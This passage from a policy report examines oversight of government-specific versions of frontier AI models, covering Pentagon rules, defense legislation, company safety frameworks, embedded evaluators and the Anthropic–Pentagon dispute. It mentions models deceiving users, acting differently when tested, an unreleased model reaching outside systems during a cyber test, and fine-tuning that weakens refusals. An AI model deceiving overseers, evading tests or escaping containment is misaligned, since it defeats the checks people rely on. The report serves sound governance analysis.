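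The directive can apply to training when the model is part of a weapon. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon must test it again to make sure its safety features still work. Fine-tuning the model that steers an attack drone could therefore require new tests. A chatbot that suggests targets to an officer is much harder to bring under the directive, because the officer still decides and the chatbot does not fire anything. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, although hacking is one of the most dangerous things frontier models can do.

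NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair for language models. The 2023 version does require AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, but those principles don't set a pass mark for testers to use.

In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered the directive updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. There is no public sign of the update either. If it exists, Congress should know, because the defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

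The military's targeting doctrine has moved further toward autonomy. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished version that officials approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says completely autonomous systems may be needed. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so the response doesn't contradict the doctrine's account of future ones. The doctrine also recognizes a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

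### The January 2026 strategy and the senators' criticism

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is mainly about speed. It called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It also set up a board that can waive internal requirements, including those for testing and certification, unless a statute imposes them.

The strategy sets no rules for how a company trains a model, but the 30-day target limits the time for the work that follows. A developer that fine-tunes a government copy of each new release would have 30 days to prepare the data, train the copy, test it and get it through the security checks for a classified network. The training might take a day, but careful testing takes longer and would be the obvious step to cut.

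On 25 March, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five other Democratic senators wrote to several suppliers, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. In the letters, which Senator Warner's office (2026) released, the senators called the strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance. They accused the Pentagon of disregarding legal oversight and technical testing, and said it had routinely sidelined military lawyers.

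The senators cited M-25-21 as a model of good governance, but the memorandum excludes national security systems. The Pentagon therefore did not violate it by leaving its rules out of a strategy for warfare, though the senators' criticism holds as an argument about good practice.

Their questions were more useful than the comparison. They asked each company which models it had supplied, on which networks, and whether it had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They also asked how engineers with security clearances could warn executives without them, and whether a contract limited what the company could tell Congress.

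The companies had until 3 April to answer, but a letter can't force them to, and the senators were in the minority. Democrats won both houses in November, so they will control the committees from January 2027 and could use subpoenas. Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials in September with concerns that the rush to adopt AI might have led to faulty military operations.

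The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command already supply the necessary limits. The White House took the same view in June, when it blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI. This position answers many questions about use, since a commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for it whatever software recommended the target. But it doesn't deal well with training, because a commander is unlikely to find out from daily use that fine-tuning has made a model willing to explain how to culture a pathogen.

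### The defense authorization acts

Congress can set binding rules for the Pentagon through the defense authorization act it passes every year. Four provisions of the act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, are relevant to frontier models.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a department-wide policy on AI security, including attacks that tamper with models | Security throughout a model's life |
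| 1513 | Set security requirements for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Protection of weights and training data, including at the developer |
| 1533 | Write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assess major AI systems by January 2028 | Models that the Pentagon uses |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on AI more advanced than today's, with a report due in January 2027 | Future policy |

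Section 1513 comes closest to covering the developer's own training work. Once the Pentagon writes the section's security requirements into contracts, a company would have to protect the weights of a government copy, and the data used to train it, from theft and tampering. Because the section addresses security, a company could meet these requirements with a model that gives terrible advice.

Section 1533 could do more for safety, depending on what the Pentagon counts as a model. If each fine-tuned copy needs its own assessment, testers would have to examine how its refusals and capabilities have changed. If the commercial model's assessment also covers its fine-tuned copies, the versions altered for the Pentagon may go unassessed.

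The 2027 bill has attracted more attention for its rules on weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in charge of lethal force. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*. Kelly's provision concerns how AI is used, so it would apply equally to fine-tuned and ordinary models.

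### Who checks, and with how many people

The best recent evidence on compliance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report of 14 October on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. GAO surveyed one official from each project. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage.

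Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also only guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The staffing figures are harder to discount. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

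The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about 45. Its expertise is in ships, aircraft and missiles, and it may never learn of a chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a software service. The NSA and CDAO know more about language models, but both are also responsible for getting AI to the military.

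Inspectors general employ investigators with security clearances, who can look into a contract, a test or a complaint from an engineer, but their independence is limited. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The law also lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security, though he must give Congress his reasons. An inquiry into a model on a secret network could easily fall within that power.

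The armed services and intelligence committees can demand testimony, withhold money and change the law. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they are planning, but an agency could reasonably think fine-tuning a translation model is too minor to report.

Congress doesn't always get the information the law requires. In September 2026, senators from both parties complained about a legally required classified briefing on the National Defense Strategy, according to *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report," said Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services committee. Another Republican, Jim Banks, said the briefing had answered all his questions. The briefing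 was not about AI, but if committee members struggle to get a required update on the country's main defense strategy, they are unlikely to hear about a fine-tuned model that no statute mentions.

### Classified reports and cleared evaluators

Warner and his colleagues invited the companies to send details of their models and networks by classified courier if necessary. Congress could make this routine by including a classified notice to the armed services and intelligence committees in any duty to report model copies with changed weights. The Pentagon already gives the defense committees an annual report on its special access programs, which are more sensitive than most fine-tuned chatbots and have stricter secrecy than ordinary classified work. It also normally notifies the committees before it starts a new program of this kind.

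The executive branch would probably object that the president controls access to classified information. Presidents of both parties have taken this position when signing laws that require reports, and the Supreme Court gave them some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a navy laborer's security clearance. In practice, the two branches usually negotiate over who may read a report and how much detail they see.

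A more troubling objection is that secret reports may accomplish very little. A senator who learns something alarming can't tell voters, outside experts or most of her staff. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of its surveillance powers, but he could not describe it. The public learned the details from a leak in 2013. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring an unclassified summary that gives, for example, the number of modified models in service and how many had new safety tests.

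Cleared outside evaluators would add technical skill that the committees lack. Congress set a precedent in 1988 when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent civilian agency whose cleared experts examine safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The board cannot close a plant, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations. A similar board for AI could test the government's copies of models for dangers that their users have no reason to look for.

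The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear plant runs for decades, while a company may replace a model within months. A board that took half a year over each review would always be examining obsolete versions. Few people have both a security clearance and experience testing frontier models, and the companies can pay them far more than a government board could. The board might also need its own copies of powerful models without their filters, which would give foreign spies another place to steal them from.

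NSPM-11 could help with the shortage of people. In it, Trump ordered a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it, and told the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, to develop standard testing methods. He also ordered officials to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. These experts could do much of what a safety board would do if they had clearances and could choose what to test. But their role under the memorandum is to support the government's own AI work as needed, so the agencies that use the models would probably decide what the experts examine.

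## Whether company safety frameworks cover government models

No published federal rule requires a developer to report how it trained a government version of a model, and secrecy limits what the states can learn about these versions. The developers' own safety frameworks are therefore the rules most likely to lead to testing. The frameworks contain no general exemption for government customers. But Anthropic promises risk reports only on models it deploys publicly or uses itself, and OpenAI lets a committee of its leaders decide whether a fine-tuned copy needs new tests.

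### Safety frameworks and usage policies

In a safety framework, the developer chooses a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale hacking and AI that escapes control, and sets a capability threshold for each. It tests its models against those thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one.

A usage policy covers what customers do with a model. It can forbid a police force from using a model to track protesters, even if the model has no dangerous abilities. An intelligence agency could also follow every term of the policy and still have a model that would help an employee design a pathogen.

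Safety frameworks mostly do not cover ordinary military accidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a model mistaking a school for a barracks would fall far below that threshold.

The companies' statements about defense work are mostly about how their models are used. In July 2026 OpenAI published a set of National Security Principles, and its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that they apply to its Pentagon work. The document presents the principles as a way to be clear about how governments can and cannot use OpenAI's technology, which is separate from how OpenAI tests a model before delivering it.

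### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under this voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains what the company's models can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Each Risk Report must cover "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover models that Anthropic uses internally if they pose much greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than the models in earlier reports. The policy does not define "publicly deployed", but Claude Gov falls outside the ordinary meaning of the phrase because Anthropic restricts it to people who work in classified environments. Claude Gov is not an internal model either, because customers use it. Read literally,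 the policy requires no Risk Report on a model that Anthropic supplies only to intelligence agencies.

Some of Anthropic's wording supports a wider reading. At the start of the same passage, Anthropic promises more broadly to cover the risks of its "models and actions". In its online record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the reports as covering "all our deployed models", without the word "publicly". Anthropic may not have had Claude Gov in mind when it wrote the narrower phrase, but it did consider governments elsewhere in the policy, warning that a model might one day sabotage the work of a government that relies on it.

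Anthropic may voluntarily add other models to a report without committing itself to anything further. It may also analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping Claude Gov with the commercial model would be reasonable, but Anthropic would have to explain why the commercial model's results still hold for Claude Gov.

Anthropic's policy has no test that a small fine-tuning run would trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. A copy that differs only in refusing less would not meet that condition. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, but even a public model could take about seven months to appear in a Risk Report. That would happen if Anthropic released the model just after one report's cut-off date, published that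 report 30 days later and published the next one six months after that.

Anthropic plans "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" for vetted customers. Classifier guards are filters that block requests about such things as biological weapons. In October 2024 the company said it would choose these customers by judging a partner's general trustworthiness and the benefits of its project. It called this vetting a "compensating control" for the safeguards it adjusted. The plan was not binding and gave safety testing as its example, but a defense agency fits the description of such a customer well.

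Anthropic's policy of that month required access controls and monitoring for trusted users, instead of the intensive red-teaming required for general access. Claude Gov has strict access controls, but Anthropic can't see the scores from the model's monitor, so the monitoring is useful only if the customer does it.

One commitment in Anthropic's current policy applies whether or not a model is public. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic gives "deployment partnerships" as an example, and a Pentagon agreement is surely a major contract. Anthropic does not promise to publish the officer's conclusions.

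### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a level whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. A customer on a classified network is outside the company, so OpenAI would have to test a frontier model that it trained from scratch for the Pentagon.

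OpenAI lists "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" as a reason to apply its framework again, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. But under a footnote, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the High level "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe the fine-tuned copy has become significantly more capable.

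In April 2025 that footnote exempted most fine-tuned copies, because OpenAI believed that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, puts the Astra model at the Critical level for hacking, so a copy that OpenAI fine-tuned from Astra would not qualify for the exemption.

Suppose the hypothetical developer followed OpenAI's framework and its base model had reached the High level for biology. Before releasing the commercial version, the developer would have written a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each. If that report relied on the model's refusals, it would not apply to the copy that the developer had trained to refuse less for the intelligence agency, and the developer would need a new argument that the copy was safe to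 deliver.

OpenAI's framework includes "trust-based access", which suits government customers. It amounts to a claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the severe harm in question. OpenAI already gives selected governments special access. It reports cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan and others, and wider access to a model called GPT-Rosalind for US and allied officials who work on public health and biodefense. Because governments are so easy to classify as trusted, the framework does not need an exception for them.

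OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the company's safety framework covers a model when this is unclear. The group consists of OpenAI leaders, and top management can reject its recommendations on safeguards. The framework mentions classified information only in connection with nuclear and radiological weapons, where OpenAI would consult the US government about strengthening the company's safeguards.

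OpenAI publishes a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for EU purposes. It applies to covered models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", and its scope statement makes no exception for military customers. The framework is probably OpenAI's most significant written commitment on government versions of its models, because California can penalize a developer that breaks its own published framework. It also lists how OpenAI expects to hear of incidents, including automated monitoring, reports from users and employees, and the press. Most of these channels would work badly or not at all on a classified network.

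OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It has no separate category for government models, so a government version of a model would again count as an external deployment.

OpenAI was preparing a new version of the main framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI still applied the existing version when it classified Astra two weeks later. The new version could settle how the company treats copies fine-tuned from its most dangerous models.

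### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels, Google reviews a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk enough. It reassesses later versions of the model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Delivering a model to the Pentagon could count as an external launch, but a copy that refused fewer requests and performed no better would probably not need a new assessment.

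xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025, comes closest to an exception for government. To limit risk, the company may reserve the full functionality of a future Grok model for trusted parties, and it names government agencies among them. It therefore treats the state as a customer that can safely receive more than the public does.

By contrast, one of xAI's limits applies directly to refusals. The company wants its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. If xAI trained a copy of Grok to answer more of them for an agency, the copy might exceed the limit even if the training added no new knowledge. xAI would then have to decide whether the limit applied to a trusted customer.

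Both texts predate California's publication requirement, and later versions may differ. Google and xAI reportedly agreed to remove some "model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon. Neither company is known to have explained how this is consistent with its framework.

Because the Anthropic and OpenAI texts are more specific, it's possible to compare how they would treat a version that only one agency receives.

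| Kind of change | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| New hosting only | The report on the commercial model covers the same weights | Earlier reports normally still apply |
| Changed safeguards | Trusted users may be exempt from filters, and no separate report is due | May count as a significant change in deployment conditions |
| Fine-tuned behavior | No report is due on a literal reading | No extra measures are normally due if the base model is below High, otherwise it depends on whether earlier reports still fit |
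| Training on government data | No report is due on a literal reading | As for fine-tuned behavior, with more reason to expect new abilities |
| Trained for government from the start | No report is due on a literal reading | Covered, if it is a frontier model |

### What the companies say about their government versions

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Anthropic did not name the tests, give results or identify any outside tester.

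Under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic made a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. In the hypothetical case, the agency's copy added 0.005 percent to the computation of its base model, so fine-tuning on that scale would have fallen far short of the fourfold threshold.

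Anthropic's statement about testing Claude Gov would be true whether the company tested the model more thoroughly than its policy required or put it through the usual process, in which a slightly changed model gets a short check.

A system card reports a developer's test results for a new model. None of the four companies is known to have published one for a government version. Anthropic could also discuss Claude Gov in a Risk Report, but the policy, read literally, would not require it to.

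OpenAI made more detailed promises in February 2026 about its agreement for classified networks. It said it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, would run and update the classifiers itself, and was not supplying "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models". It also said safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop".

The statement about training rules out very little. OpenAI could train a model to refuse, fine-tune a copy to refuse less often on military subjects, and still truthfully say that the copy had safety training. The statement is compatible with a model like the "Mission Models" the Pentagon wanted, however they were finally defined. "Guardrails off" is equally vague, because a company can weaken a filter without switching it off.

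OpenAI's promise of cleared researchers is the most useful one, since they could test the copy of the model that the military runs. OpenAI did not say how many there would be, what they could see or whether they could stop a deployment. It said its classifiers would let it check that the Pentagon respected its limits on surveillance and weapons, but classifiers built for that purpose would not necessarily detect a question about culturing a virus.

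These promises are hard to compare with the contract. OpenAI published the contract's wording on surveillance and weapons, but it described its control of the safety stack without quoting the contract. Any terms on that control might be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

OpenAI also claimed that other developers had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov has no blocking filter, which supports part of this claim, but the model is trained to refuse some requests, so Anthropic does not rely on its usage policy alone.

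No outsider has publicly verified either company's account. The Pentagon tests new Claude models before using them, but it is the customer. The federal court in California did not have to decide whether Anthropic had tested Claude Gov well enough.

### Whether testing the base model is enough

Developers have a serious argument for not repeating every test on a government version. OpenAI's framework already calls for capability tests on a version that rarely refuses, and the results show roughly what a lightly fine-tuned copy could do. Repeating months of expert work on each copy would be expensive and would probably reveal little.

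The argument works best for a version that differs only in where it is hosted, because the weights are the same. Even then, the developer's tests don't cover everything in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also assess whether someone could steal the weights, and the security of a copy in a government data center depends on other people's guards, networks and staff. That security may well be better than the developer's, but the developer's own assessment can't show that.

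When a company changes a model's safeguards for a government customer, a test of the unfiltered model measures the relevant abilities, but it is harder to decide whether the result justifies release. A developer releases a model with dangerous abilities because it believes that filters will keep most people from using those abilities. Without the filters, the case for release depends on who the users are. Governments screen their employees carefully, but screening sometimes fails. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Trust in an agency is a good reason to relax some filters, but a weaker reason to relax all of them for every employee with access.

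Safety frameworks also cover misalignment, which capability tests do not address. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include alignment tests as well as capability tests. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, so a good alignment result for the commercial model is weak evidence about a copy fine-tuned for government use. The developer could repeat the alignment tests on that copy without classified data, because they test the model's general conduct.

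Training on government data can add abilities that the base model lacked. An agency might supply its private collection of software flaws, and a model trained on them could attack systems that the commercial model could not. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The developer or the agency needs to run new capability tests on a model trained this way, in the field that the data came from.

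A model trained from scratch for government has no base model whose test results could carry over. The developer might argue that it used the same methods and much the same data as for a commercial model. That similarity would help it decide what to test first.

A sensible rule would require less than a complete new assessment in most cases. The developer could rerun its automated tests and alignment tests on each copy with changed weights, and reserve the expensive expert studies for copies trained on sensitive data. OpenAI's framework already separates automated tests from "deep dives", so it provides a way to do this.

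### Developers as judges of their own models

Heidy Khlaaf's objection that companies have a conflict of interest applies to these frameworks. She told The Intercept that letting companies decide what counts as a risk in life-or-death matters is a "subversion of democratic processes". The developer sets the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money if the model passes. When the customer is the Pentagon, the developer also risks losing political favor if the model fails.

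Other critics find the promises themselves too weak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, describes it as better organized than the previous one but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This weakness matters most for models on secret networks, where outsiders can't find and publish ways around poor safeguards as they would with a public chatbot.

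In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety commitments by moving its most ambitious standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Defense sales illustrate this competitive pressure, since the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work with competitors' models within months.

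OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, but only after OpenAI rigorously confirms this and publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI would have difficulty meeting either condition for classified models, because it can't inspect what a competitor has installed on a classified network and the Pentagon might not let it publish the acknowledgment.

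The companies can reply that they know their models best and that few outsiders have the skills or computers to test them. They can also point to internal checks. Anthropic shows its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report. But these checks depend on people seeing the evidence, and most of those 200 employees presumably lack the clearance to read about an intelligence agency's model.

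Self-review sometimes finds faults. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. The second fault was more important because weak tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all of the lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders could not check that judgment either.

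Anthropic says in its policy that, instead of self-assessment, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic thus concedes most of Khlaaf's point, but it does not say who could make these decisions for classified models.

### Whether the embedded evaluators will see classified work

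In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual short test of a finished model just before release is not enough. Severe risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many also depend on the controls around the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. It also applies to government versions, since an evaluator who tests only the commercial release will not test a copy that the developer fine-tuned afterwards.

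Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October, it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also taking part.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they are good choices but have too little access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, although it may satisfy the White House accord.

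Neither company is known to have promised these evaluators access to classified work. Employee-like access would not provide it, because ordinary employees can't see classified work either. Federal rules also make it difficult to get an evaluator cleared, since a contractor may request clearances only for as many people as it needs to carry out its classified contracts, and an outside critic doesn't contribute to that work. The Pentagon could solve this by writing outside evaluation into the contract, which would make the evaluator's work part of what the company has to deliver.

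Accenture would probably find it easiest to qualify, because its federal subsidiary already employs many people with clearances. It is also the least independent of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. An evaluator that sells services to the Pentagon would also have an incentive to please the Pentagon.

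Restrictions on publication would be a further obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, mainly to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions. For classified work, the government would decide what could be published, whatever the companies agreed to.

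Reuters also reported that the negotiators were considering a rule against testers working inside two developers at once. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would divide the few testers with clearances among the companies.

Evaluators without clearances could still learn a lot about government versions. Many national security systems are unclassified, and a developer may fine-tune a model on its own examples before any classified information is involved. METR could ask Anthropic whether it reran its safety tests on the latest Claude Gov model, who decided which tests to skip, and whether the Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed the contract. Anthropic could answer some of these questions without revealing which agency uses the model or for what.

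## Who sets the limits on military use

A safety framework may lead a developer to test a government version of its model, but it does not limit how the government may use the model afterwards. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over those limits for most of 2026, in public and in two federal courts. The dispute began over contract terms, but the most consequential ruling so far, from the federal appeals court in Washington, depended on how Anthropic trains Claude.

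### Policies, contracts and technical controls

A company can limit military use through its usage policy, through the customer's contract, or through technical controls that it runs itself.

The usage policy is the easiest limit to change, because the company writes it alone. In February 2025, Google deleted a similar rule, the 2018 pledge in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, though outsiders could at least compare the old text with the new one.

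Both sides must agree to change a contract, but they can do so in secret, and a customer as large as the Pentagon can make the next contract depend on the change. Anthropic's limits on the military combined a contract with a usage policy, since the Pentagon's suppliers had to accept a special usage policy to use Claude.

Technical controls include classifiers, trained refusals and the choice of where a model runs. They affect even users who have never read the contract. A company that operates its own filter can change it in a few hours, but on a classified network the company may need the customer to install the new version.

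AI companies can set limits on military use more easily than they can detect breaches. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's military policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the military used Claude. If an officer broke the policy, a colleague, a military lawyer or an inspector general might notice, but Anthropic would probably find out later, from a supplier or a newspaper.

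Even asking about a model's military use carried a risk for its developer. An Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and the Pentagon later cited the inquiry as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told officials that the company had no objection to that use.

A company is more likely to detect a forbidden use if it can read a classifier's results, but the classifier has to recognize that the use is forbidden. A request to map the movements of 10,000 phones looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

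### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's standard usage policy forbids many things that militaries and intelligence agencies routinely do, so the company makes exceptions. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes these in general terms. The company may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The document's example is foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". For these customers, Anthropic keeps its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons.

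Before it makes an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the law lets the agency do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company, and how much "independent and democratic oversight" the agency is under. These are sensible questions, but answering them requires a private company to judge whether Congress and the courts supervise an agency well enough, which is close to what the Pentagon came to resent.

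Anthropic's public page, dated 16 March 2026, is a poor guide to what the military had agreed to. By January, the policy for Pentagon suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Few readers of the page would guess that Anthropic permitted military cyberattacks, though the company may not consider a lawful one "malicious".

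The page also limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade for models that need only Anthropic's baseline protections. Anthropic had been releasing its most capable models at level 3 since May 2025. Read literally, the exceptions would not have covered those models, so the contracts must either have used older models or departed from the page's terms.

### From "all lawful uses" to the ban

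The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under its special policy, and its security agency had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

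Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits on military use. It still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous warfare mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some kinds of personal data, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles that analysts would not have had time to compile. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

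Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts from December 2025 to March 2026. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, this is the Pentagon's best complaint, because having to call would be absurd with a missile in the air. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

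In January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI services contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused.

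Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The act, which Biden had used to demand reports on training, also lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense orders. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court had to decide how far the act reaches. Ordering Anthropic to supply an existing model on different contract terms would have been a fairly natural use of the act, but making it retrain a model to stop refusing would have gone much further, because the company did not sell such a product.

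Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He issued the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

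The two sides disagreed mostly about who would decide on future military uses. It is unclear whether either limit would have stopped anything the military was doing at the time. In the spring, the military said it was using AI tools in the war with Iran and that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it.

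### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and their wording explains most of the difference between the results.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
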